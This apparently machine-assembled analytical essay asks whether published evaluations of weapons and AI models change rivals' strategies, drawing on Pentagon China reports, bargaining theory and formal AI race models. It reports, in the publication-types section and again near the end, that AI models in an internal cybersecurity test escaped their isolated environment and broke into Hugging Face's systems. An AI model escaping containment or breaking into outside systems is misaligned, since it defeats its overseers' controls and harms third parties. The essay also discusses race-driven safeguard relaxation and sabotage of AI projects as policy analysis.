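# Do published capability evaluations change what rivals plan, build and fear?

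## What a published capability evaluation is and how a rival might react to it

A published capability evaluation is a public assessment of what a weapon, a military force or an AI model can do. Its publisher may be the owner, an adversary or a third party. The United States has published one on China's armed forces every year for a quarter of a century, and more recently AI developers and government institutes have begun to publish them on AI models. Rivals read both kinds, but it is hard to establish whether this changes what they plan, build and fear, because a state that changes course after a publication may have had other reasons.

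The US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, estimated that China had "likely" loaded more than 100 silos with intercontinental missiles and held a little over 600 nuclear warheads. Analysts had to infer those figures from outside. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) describes how a team at the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks nuclear forces, examined the same silo fields in commercial satellite images and could not find enough evidence to confirm that the silos had been loaded. The Pentagon may have relied on human sources or intercepted communications instead.

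In the second example, the testers could operate what they were testing. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that the length of the cyber tasks that leading AI models can complete on their own was doubling every few months. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites this finding but cautions that scores vary with the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the skill of the user. In one biology study, people without expertise who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that using models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. A rival who read only the first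 study would overestimate how much the models help.

With the missiles, the doubt is mostly about whether the claims are true, while with the models it is mostly about what the results mean. Another difference is that China learns from the Pentagon how much Washington can see, or thinks it can see, but nothing about its own silos.

### Four kinds of publication

The first kind is a party's report on itself. AI developers routinely issue system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. They also report incidents. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Such an admission is easier to believe than a boast, but it also shows how capable the models are. Military parades are a looser equivalent. In September 2025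 China displayed new nuclear weapons at a parade in Beijing, including a canister whose markings Korda reads as a sign of a silo-based missile.

A state's report on its adversary, such as the Pentagon's, usually also has a domestic audience. The US Defense Intelligence Agency released an unclassified forecast of missile threats, titled "Golden Dome for America", to show what an American missile shield could face, according to AFCEA's *The DIA Predicts Missile Threats for Next 10 Years*. A Chinese or Russian reader has to guess how much of such a document the agency wrote for Congress. These reports now cover more than weapons. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major theme of that year's American threat assessment.

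Third parties test or count what belongs to someone else, as the British institute does with AI models. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts China's stockpile at approximately 600 warheads, close to the Pentagon's figure. The two figures are not independent, since open-source researchers use the Pentagon's reports. Not everyone will accept a given evaluator as a third party, either. Beijing may see a British government institute as an arm of America's ally.

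Rivals also react to leaked evaluations. On 22 December 2025, a day before the Pentagon released its report, Reuters described a draft that included the silo estimate. BOL News' *China likely loaded more than 100 ICBMs in silo fields, says Pentagon* quoted the Chinese embassy as replying that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires. *Pentagon’s Claim of China’s ICBM a Pretext* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reported that the foreign ministry was also answering questions by the next day. A leak can persuade where an official text does not because it seems to show what officials tell each other, and officials who know this sometimes leak on purpose.

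### From publication to changed strategy

Any of these publications can alter a rival's strategy only if the rival's decision-makers see the evaluation, believe it, and revise their own estimate because of it. They must then judge themselves more or less threatened than before, and finally change their spending, military doctrine, secrecy or diplomacy.

For great powers, noticing a rival's published evaluation is easier than believing it, although a press office's response within a day does not prove that military planners have studied the report. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, quotes one of the senior national security figures interviewed for it about AI: "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." People can also believe the wrong thing, as Americans did in the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, when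 they credited the Soviet Union with a lead it did not have.

A rival may believe everything in an evaluation and still have no reason to change its view of the capability described. This is normal when a state reports on its adversary's arsenal, because the adversary already knows what it owns. After reading the Pentagon's count of China's arsenal, Beijing might revise its view of American intelligence, or of what Congress will now pay for.

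Threat perception is a decision-maker's estimate of the harm a rival could do, which depends on capability, and the harm it is likely to do, which also depends on intent. A capability evaluation gives direct evidence only about the first. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of Britain and France after Hitler's rise, when each felt safer as the other armed. The same weapons in German hands would have made them feel less safe. Karl Mueller, writing with Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whatever its actual state. If so, a wrong evaluation that is widely believed may matter more than an accurate one that nobody believes.

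Even if every earlier step happens, a rival may not respond. It may lack the money or organisation to do so; the former US navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mostly on how well they assimilate it. Or it may feel safe enough to wait. Jervis recalls that American opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought the country could tolerate a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would be catastrophic. A rival may also respond by hiding more, which would not show up in its budget.

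### Private information and the security dilemma

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) makes the classic argument for why it matters so much whether rivals have accurate estimates of each other. War harms both sides, so two rational states should always be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. Fearon asks what stops them.

Suppose two states dispute something worth $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both put the odds at fifty-fifty, each expects $30 from war ($50 minus $20), so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain it would win, each expects $80, and $100 can't be split to give both that much. More generally, let *p* be the first state's estimate of its own chance of winning and *r* the second state's estimate of its own. With these costs, no split satisfies both once *p* + *r* exceeds 1.4.

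Rational leaders with the same facts should arrive at the same odds. Fearon therefore traces the disagreement to private information, meaning what one side knows about its own capability or resolve and the other side does not. Publishing that information does not reliably settle the disagreement, because states have reasons to mislead. They may exaggerate their strength to deter an attack or win concessions, or conceal a strength that would be more useful as a surprise. If merely announcing strength made the other side demand less, weak states would do it as readily as strong ones, and the listener would learn nothing. A signal is informative when it involves an expense or risk that a weaker state would be unwilling to accept, such as the expense of building weapons or the risk of mobilising troops. Some of these signals themselves make war more likely.

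The 1904 war between Japan and Russia shows the problem. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. It was willing to compromise, and it might have got better terms if the Russians had known what it knew. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining how it planned to win would have made it harder for Japan to win.

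Capability evaluations of AI models partly avoid this difficulty, because a rival can run the tests itself when a developer releases a model to the public. When the developer keeps the model in-house, the rival can't check the results and is in the same position as the Russians were. Even better testing cannot remove the commitment problem, Fearon's second explanation for war, in which states that agree about their relative strength may still fight because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain later. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to superintelligent AI and treats commitment as the more serious problem. An accurate evaluation could even make that problem worse by showing the weaker side how little time it has left.

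Fearon writes about war, and most reactions to a publication stop far short of that. The security dilemma is more useful for understanding arms budgets and general suspicion. Jervis defines it as the fact that many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, so it threatened Germany whether or not Britain meant it to. Each side may arm out of fear and see the other's arms as proof of aggression.

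Jervis thinks inspection can help when two rivals would each cooperate if they expected the other to, because it eases immediate worries and gives warning of later ones. Sarah Kreps makes a similar case for AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Outsiders cannot count progress in AI as they count missiles, because it sits in code, data and private computing clusters. Kreps lists published evaluations among the signs that would let rivals follow one another's progress and adjust their expectations. This seems right but incomplete. A more exact count of British ships would not have reassured the Germans, because they objected to what the fleet could do and had not misjudged its size.

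### Telling cause from coincidence

Whenever a rival changes course after a publication, five questions help to decide whether the publication had anything to do with it.

1. Does the timing fit? Liang (2026), in *The season for speculation*, a commentary in a Chinese state magazine, points out that the US Senate passed its annual defence bill on 17 December 2025. The Pentagon released its China report six days later, so the published text cannot have moved that vote, although senators may have heard the same things earlier in briefings.

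2. Do the rival's own documents name the evaluation? Press statements count for little here. In Xinhua's *Defense ministry denounces US report hyping 'China military threat'* (2025), a Chinese spokesperson expresses "strong dissatisfaction" with the Pentagon's report. A year earlier, Xinhua's *China refutes US irresponsible report on military, security developments* (2024) carried much the same complaint from the foreign ministry. This shows that Beijing notices the reports and dislikes them. A budget request or an internal directive that cited one would be much better evidence, though officials do cite a rival's strength to justify what they already wanted.

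3. Was the change already under way? In 2020 the Pentagon forecast that China's stockpile, then in the low 200s, would double within a decade. By 2024 it had roughly tripled. Someone with only those dates could argue that the forecast provoked the build-up. It is far more likely that the forecast was simply too low, and that China had planned much of the expansion before anyone in Beijing read it.

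4. Had secret intelligence said the same? If a government's spies had already told it what a rival later published, the publication added little. Japan in 1904 acted on what its own intelligence service had found out. For recent cases, such as China's response to the published tests of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, the secret record is closed and this question may have no answer for decades.

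5. Does some other event explain it? The Department of War reports that China's army has moved quickly to absorb lessons from the war in Ukraine about autonomous systems and satellite communications. Anyone who credits a Western evaluation of drones with a Chinese turn towards drones has to rule out the war first.

If a rival changed its plans before the evaluation was published, leaked or shared in a briefing, the evaluation did not cause the change. An earlier programme or a secret source only weakens the claim that it did, because a publication can still speed up a programme or help its supporters win an argument over funding. The best evidence would be a document that names the evaluation, followed by a clear break with the previous plan.

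There are four main views of what such evidence will show. The first is that publication makes rivals race, because the side that is behind learns from each new result how far it has to go and has a stronger case for spending more. The second is that publication makes restraint possible, because a state that can see what its rival has need not prepare for the worst it can imagine. The third is that states publish to steer their rivals, and choose what to reveal with that aim. The fourth, held by sceptics, is that published assessments change little, because governments act on secret intelligence, existing plans and events.

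## The case that publication makes rivals race

On the first view, a published evaluation can do harm even when it is accurate, its publisher means well and its readers act sensibly. A developer that finds itself close behind learns that it might win by going a little faster, and the quickest way to do that is often to spend less on testing and safeguards. The leader sees the same results, expects this response and hurries too. A state that finds itself far behind may instead decide to stop the leader by sabotage or force. The usual historical example is the American reaction to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, and a later section covers how well it fits.

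### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) turned the argument about corner-cutting into a mathematical model. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, though two teams are enough to show how it works.

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
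2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's net performance is *c* − *s*, and the team with the higher figure wins. Safety therefore costs performance one for one.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. The other team's success is worth 1 − η, where η is enmity. If η is 0, a team does not care who wins; if η is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

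A team can gain at most 1 point of performance by dropping all its precautions, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Differences in capability usually decide the race when μ is 3, but when μ is well below 1, a weak team can beat almost anyone by dropping enough precautions.

Now suppose both teams' capabilities are public, η is 0.9, and one team leads by 0.1. If the leader took every precaution, the laggard could overtake it by setting its own safety just under 0.9. It would do so because overtaking would give it almost a 90% chance of a success worth 1, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.1. The leader can foresee this and lowers its own safety, but the laggard can undercut it again, and they stop only when the laggard would no longer gain by overtaking.

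If the leader's safety is *s* and the gap in capability is Δ, the laggard must lower its own safety to *s* − Δ to win, which is also its expected payoff from racing. Its expected payoff from standing aside is (1 − η)*s*. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/η, so the leader's safety is min(1, Δ/η). With η at 0.9, widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.8 raises the leader's safety from 0.11 to 0.89 and reduces the chance of disaster from 89% to 11%. Once the gap reaches 0.9, the leader can take every precaution.

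The laggard never builds anything in this story. Its willingness to gamble is enough to make the leader dangerous.

If capabilities are private, each team knows only its own and chooses its level of safety accordingly: *c*/(η + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams choose more safety than weaker ones because they expect to win anyway.

Publication can therefore make a particular race much more dangerous or much safer. Suppose that μ = 3 and η = 0.9, as before, and that the teams have capabilities of 2 and 1.9. If neither knows the other's strength, both choose complete safety and there is no disaster. If both capabilities become public, the gap of 0.1 produces the 89% chance of disaster. But if the capabilities are 1 and 0.1, publication reduces the risk the leader takes from 47% to zero, because the leader learns how weak its rival is.

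### Average risk with and without publication

Judging publication as a policy requires averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have. For two teams with public capabilities, the average chance of disaster is η/μ − η²/(3μ²) when μ is at least η. With private capabilities, it is 1 − 2μ/(3(η + 1)) for μ up to η + 1, and (η + 1)²/(3μ²) above that. Armstrong and colleagues give general formulas for any number of teams and plot them as curves. The averages below are worked out from their model for two teams.

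| Enmity (η) | Importance of capability (μ) | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Publication roughly doubles the risk when μ is 3. When μ is 1, it lowers the risk slightly between bitter rivals and a good deal between milder ones. With enmity at 0.9, the two policies are equally dangerous when μ is about 1.4.

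At high μ, making capabilities public doubles the risk of disaster because two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak. When capabilities are private, only a weak team skimps on safety, so the winner skimps only if both teams are weak. That quickly becomes rare as μ grows, and the risk falls with the square of μ. When capabilities are public, two strong teams can frighten each other into skimping as easily as two weak ones if they are close, and close races become rare more slowly. At η = 0.9 and μ = 3, the winner skimps in about 40% of private races and 51% of public ones. When it does, the average chance of disaster is 33% in private races and 53% in public ones.

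The abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities is too broad, because the paper's own results show that public information can be safer when μ and enmity are both low. It is hard to say which value of μ describes AI. If talent and computing power matter much more than skipping tests, μ is high and publication does harm, but the race is also much safer overall.

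The safest condition in every row is complete ignorance, in which a team does not know even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this condition, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A developer also learns about its own capability from an evaluation, and in this model that knowledge is dangerous too, because a team that discovers it is weak has a reason to take more risk.

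When capabilities are public, more competitors raise the risk. With five teams instead of two, at η = 0.9 and μ = 3, it rises to 51%. The risk with private capabilities also rises, to 46%, so secrecy, which halves the risk with two teams, lowers it by only five percentage points with five. The model therefore gives little support to arguments against publication in a crowded field.

### How much depends on the smallest lead winning

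The model's weakest assumption is that the team with the higher net performance always wins, however small its lead. This makes a public race so dangerous because a trailing team that can see the leader's position knows that one small cut in safety will turn certain defeat into certain victory. A team that can't see its rival's position knows only that the same cut will make victory a little more likely. Secrecy seems to help in the model largely because it restores some of the uncertainty about who will win that the assumption unrealistically removes.

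In real technology races, developers do not know exactly how far a skipped test will advance them, and a company that releases its model second still finds customers. If a small lead only improves a developer's odds of winning, public knowledge of the gap between rivals gives them much less reason to take risks, and under some conditions it favours caution, as the next section explains. Published evaluations also reveal capabilities much less exactly than the race model assumes. Supporters of the racing view can reply that a contest for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might have only one winner. That is possible, but their conclusion then depends on a claim about superintelligence that no evaluation of today's models can settle.

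*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, uses a richer model in which two states learn over time and can delay deploying a technology until they understand it better. In this model, a close race is not always the most dangerous. A laggard that is very far behind gives up, but one that is somewhat closer and would hate to lose may cut corners on safety because that is its only chance of winning. If it then draws level, the shared risk falls. When enmity is only moderate, catching up instead makes the race more dangerous. Greater enmity either raises the risk or has no effect on it. As an illustration, the paper suggests that Britain would hardly trade safety for speed to match a new American weapon, while Russia might.

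This work varies the rivals' positions but not what they know about those positions, so it is only indirect evidence about publication. Still, it suggests that the harm depends on who reads the results. The same benchmark score could push a hostile rival that is behind into taking risks but have no effect on a friendly one.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies adjust their safeguards to one another. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy in 2025 that allowed it to relax its safeguards if others did so. To use such a policy, a company needs to know what its rivals have built and how they protect it, and system cards are an obvious place to look. Brundage also observes that system cards typically describe external tests lasting days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model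 back for many months. He attributes the change partly to better-established procedures and partly to competition. But a rival's popular product would create much the same pressure without a system card, so the shorter tests are evidence that competition makes companies less cautious, but only weak evidence that publication does.

### Attacking before the rival finishes

A state that can't win a race, or doesn't want to run one, may try to stop its rival. Political scientists call it a preventive attack when a state uses force now because its rival will be stronger later. This is an example of Fearon's commitment problem, since the rising state can't credibly promise not to use its future strength.

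*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models this for nuclear weapons. One state has a weapons programme that must pass through two stages, each of random length. A second state learns which stage the programme has reached, but only in some periods. The second state can attack at any time, but if the programme succeeds first, it will have to make larger concessions from then on.

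If the weapons would shift power enough to justify a war and the two sides have made no deal, the watching state tolerates the programme in its first stage but attacks as soon as it learns that the second has begun. It may also attack without such news, because the longer it hears nothing, the more likely it thinks it is that the second stage has begun. If each stage has a one-in-five chance of completion each year and no bomb has appeared, the formula in Bas and Coe's appendix puts the state's estimate of that probability at 17% after one year without news, 50% after five and 67% after ten. Bas and Coe call it a mistaken war if the state attacks on this basis while the programme is still in its first stage.

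In this model, publishing reliable reports on the programme would have the same effect as giving the watcher better intelligence. Mistaken wars become less likely, because the watcher seldom goes long enough without news to act on suspicion. But war can still become more likely overall, because the watcher catches more programmes in their second stage. Bas and Coe find that this usually happens, and that better monitoring reduces the overall chance of war only when monitoring was poor and the watcher impatient to begin with. This is a stronger argument against disclosure than the claim that publication causes panic, because it applies to accurate reports that the reader interprets correctly.

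Bas and Coe also compared the theory with 22 historical episodes. They counted a programme as nearing success when the low end of an intelligence estimate put the weapon four years away or less. They concluded that a programme's progress, and the estimates of that progress, explain how most of these confrontations developed and ended. But Israel bombed Iraq's programme in 1981 and Syria's in 2007, though Bas and Coe code neither as nearing success in any potential attacker's view before then. For most episodes, they also had to use American estimates instead of the potential attacker's.

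These estimates were mostly secret, which is the larger difficulty for the racing view. The study is good evidence that governments consider attacking when they think a rival is close to finishing, but not that a published report would prompt an attack.

### Sabotage and attack in an AI race

Several recent works apply the same reasoning to artificial superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start by assuming, as those who want the United States to race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that China or Russia would then have good reason to see an American project as a threat to its existence, particularly if the resulting AI could disable its nuclear deterrent. Either might consider a limited cyber or conventional strike on data centres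 or chip factories, hoping that any resulting war would also stay limited.

They argue that a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not grasp how important superintelligence is, if it can keep the project secret, or if the rivals believe they can win. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required. Published evaluations make the first two conditions even harder to meet, because they show rivals what AI can do and who is furthest ahead. Their effect on the third depends on the size of the gap, but a pessimist about publication would see danger in revealing a gap of any size. A rival that reads that it is close has a reason to keep racing, while one that reads that it cannot catch up has more reason to attack.

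Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, each power holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects the others to cripple its project. They deny that they are recommending attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage might escalate, from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains, and notes that the threat alone might persuade states to police themselves. A state might then slow down if a published evaluation revealed alarming progress in its own project. But a state that threatens to sabotage any project that gets too far needs to know how far each has got, and a misleading evaluation could provoke an attack on a project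 that was years from completion. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects preventive threats as a basis for stability and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down.

There are good reasons to doubt that disclosed progress would lead to war. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that China might be content to let the United States reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks) first, and then use it more effectively than the Americans do. Bombing American laboratories would defeat that strategy, so China would do better to spy on them. In the same collection, James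 Fearon argues that AGI would not free any state from nuclear deterrence. No state could test a disarming first strike in advance, and the defender could disperse its forces, use decoys or find other ways to deliver a bomb. A nuclear power that understood this would have much less to fear from a rival's lead, though one that did not might still attack.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Most of the argument about disclosure concerns how a laggard will react to news of the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, disclosure may be more dangerous when a state that already has AGI reads that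 a rival is about to catch up.

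## The case that publication makes restraint possible

The opposite view is that secrecy leads rivals to take more risks. A government that knows little about a rival's programme usually prepares for something close to the worst case. Its rival does the same, and both take risks to beat an opponent that may be weaker than they fear. Reliable publication would let each plan for the other's actual capabilities. It could also show a developer far behind the leader that it has no real chance of winning, which would remove its reason to gamble. And if both sides want to slow down, each needs some way of checking that the other has done so.

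The race for the atomic bomb partly supports this argument. American scientists feared that Germany would build it first, and Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes that remark, but also cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became apparent that Germany would lose. So learning that a rival is failing can still change little, perhaps because by then the programme has its own staff, money and uses.

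### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues take the race model of Armstrong and colleagues and drop the assumption that the smallest lead always wins. Net performance, written *k*, is again capability minus safety, but it now only shifts the odds:

Probability that state 1 wins = e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

The number *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

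The case of two states whose capabilities are public and exactly equal shows how far luck weakens the temptation to skimp on safety. If one state lowers its safety a little, it becomes slightly more likely to win, but if it wins, its technology is slightly less likely to work. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of 2/(*m*η), where η is enmity, or at complete safety if that number is above 1. The table gives the model's chance of disaster for various gaps in capability, with both capabilities public and enmity at 0.9.

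| Gap in capability | *m* = 2 | *m* = 6 | Smallest lead always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 46% | 44% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 0% |

A tie leads to certain disaster when the smallest lead decides the race, but it carries no risk when *m* is 2. The remaining 5% in that column comes from competitors who are behind, cut safety a little and then win by luck.

Publication therefore still makes races with a wide gap safer and close races more dangerous, but which effect is larger now depends on *m*. In their main example, Emery-Xu and colleagues set enmity at 0.9 and μ, the importance of capability, at 1.44. With those values, public capabilities are safer than private ones only when *m* is below about 6.

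The switch happens because, in a very decisive public race, the laggard cuts safety until its net performance almost matches the leader's. Luck matters most when rivals are nearly equal, so a small fall in *m* makes the leader much less certain of winning. Further safety cuts then gain less, and both states quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, the winner is usually well ahead, so a little more luck hardly changes either state's choices.

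The number 6 applies to only one pair of values, so it shouldn't be given too much weight. Secrecy has only a modest advantage above the threshold in this example. The risk with private capabilities never passes 49%, while the risk with public ones reaches roughly 55% at *m* = 20 and then falls back to 49%. The earlier averages for μ = 3 show that openness in a decisive race can raise the risk by far more than it does in this example.

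Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race's decisiveness, *m*, to be low when nobody knows which approach will work and high when developers are refining something familiar. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and they became more secretive and more willing to take risks. On this reasoning, openness does the most good early. The paper suggested that confident talk of rapid AI progress might be hype, and it cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That view looks dated, because progress since then has been fast and, on many measured tasks, fairly regular. By the paper's own test, this points to higher decisiveness, so the model supports publication less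 clearly for AI today than it did in 2023.

In AI, however, the loser usually releases its model too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count towards the overall risk, both states become less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. This happens whether or not capabilities are public.

### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases, sorted by what rivals knew and how far the laggard trailed a capable leader.

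| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off an arms race, because its rivals did not know how far its program had got. In the missile race, the Soviet Union boasted without proof, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind and pressed for a rapid build-up. Sputnik showed the world that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty know they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up.

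The cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. There is only one per cell, and the people who classified them knew how each had ended. The missile race and the space race involved the same two states in the same years, and a Soviet intercontinental missile carried Sputnik into orbit, yet the missile race counts as private with a large gap and the space race as public with a small one. The large gap in missiles existed only in American estimates. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The meaning of "risk" also changes. In the model it is the chance that a hurried technology causes a disaster, but in the missile case it is mostly the size of an arsenal.

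The treaty's members also had other reasons to hold back, including access to civilian nuclear technology and fear of retaliation. The model also implies that the United States would have raced less if the Soviet Union had proved it was far ahead, which is hard to believe after the American reaction to Sputnik. A proper test would need many more races, picked without regard to how they turned out.

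### Checking that a rival has slowed down

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for it in September 2026, and the heads of several other American AI companies soon voiced support. The same month, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without a government forcing them to.

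In their model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's.

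The danger may increase with distance above the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh boil it down to an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is under the actual risks. Its size determines which kinds of behaviour are stable, meaning that neither firm would gain by departing from them:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can only race.
- From there up to (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
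- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

A racing firm adds 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time than a pacing one. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) than if both pace, because the rival's progress offsets part of the gain. When the hazard is smaller than that, even firms that fully trusted each other would rather race. The upper limit applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. By slowing down, the leader keeps the world at the safe threshold until the rival catches up, but gives up its own extra growth, (1 − *g*)α. Below the upper limit, slowing down isn't worth that loss, so two firms can keep racing even when both would prefer that neither did.

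With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety work speeds up so that *g* = 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing becomes stable at much lower levels of danger. The loss from the bad bargain can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the hazard is 0.9 and the limits are 0.5 and 1, a leader that slows down until its rival draws level and then races earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout.

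This argument assumes that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Suppose instead that a new model stays hidden inside the firm for a time *L* before its release. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can then race unseen for that long. When its rival notices and starts racing too, the cheat has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), which the rival can't close because neither can go faster than full speed. A longer lag therefore gives a firm less to fear from its rival's response.

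The effect is easy to calculate if the hazard above the threshold is constant. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, as before, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. With a hazard of 0.9, pacing forever is worth 0.40 in units of a firm's initial profit, while cheating is worth 0.34 if the rival notices immediately and 0.42 if it never does. Cheating becomes more profitable than pacing once the lag exceeds 0.61, or about seven months if the unit of time is a year. The longest lag at which pacing is still worthwhile falls to about four months with a hazard of 0.8 and about one month with a hazard of 0.6. A discount rate of 3 a year makes the firms unrealistically impatient, so the exact lengths mean little, but they show how quickly the tolerable lag shrinks as the danger falls.

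In this model, openness matters only when the hazard lies between the lower and upper limits. Below the lower limit, no amount of openness produces pacing, and above the upper limit, pacing survives any lag. Between the limits, openness makes pacing possible but does not ensure it, because racing is also stable at every lag. The model therefore offers little support for demanding more disclosure if AI's dangers are thought to be either slight or overwhelming.

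The content and timing of what a developer publishes also matter. A system card published on the day of a model's release does not shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models, inside companies to follow their internal progress. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Real evaluations would support restraint less well than the perfect observations assumed in the model. The firms in the model punish cheating by racing forever, so a single mistaken report could end their restraint. The model also assumes that a hidden AI is harmless until release, but the AI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an internal test.

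### What disclosure gives away

The main objection is that proof of restraint may also reveal weaknesses. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is the chief obstacle to limiting arms. In their model, one state wants to be sure that another doesn't arm. A deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by using what it learns to attack or build up its own arms. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe, no deal is possible.

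Their model also contains the best theoretical argument for openness. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, no matter how tempting it was to cheat or how decisive the new weapon was. A deal can become impossible only because inspectors also learn other things.

After the First World War, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could see a battleship under construction years before it was ready, so no country had to admit inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

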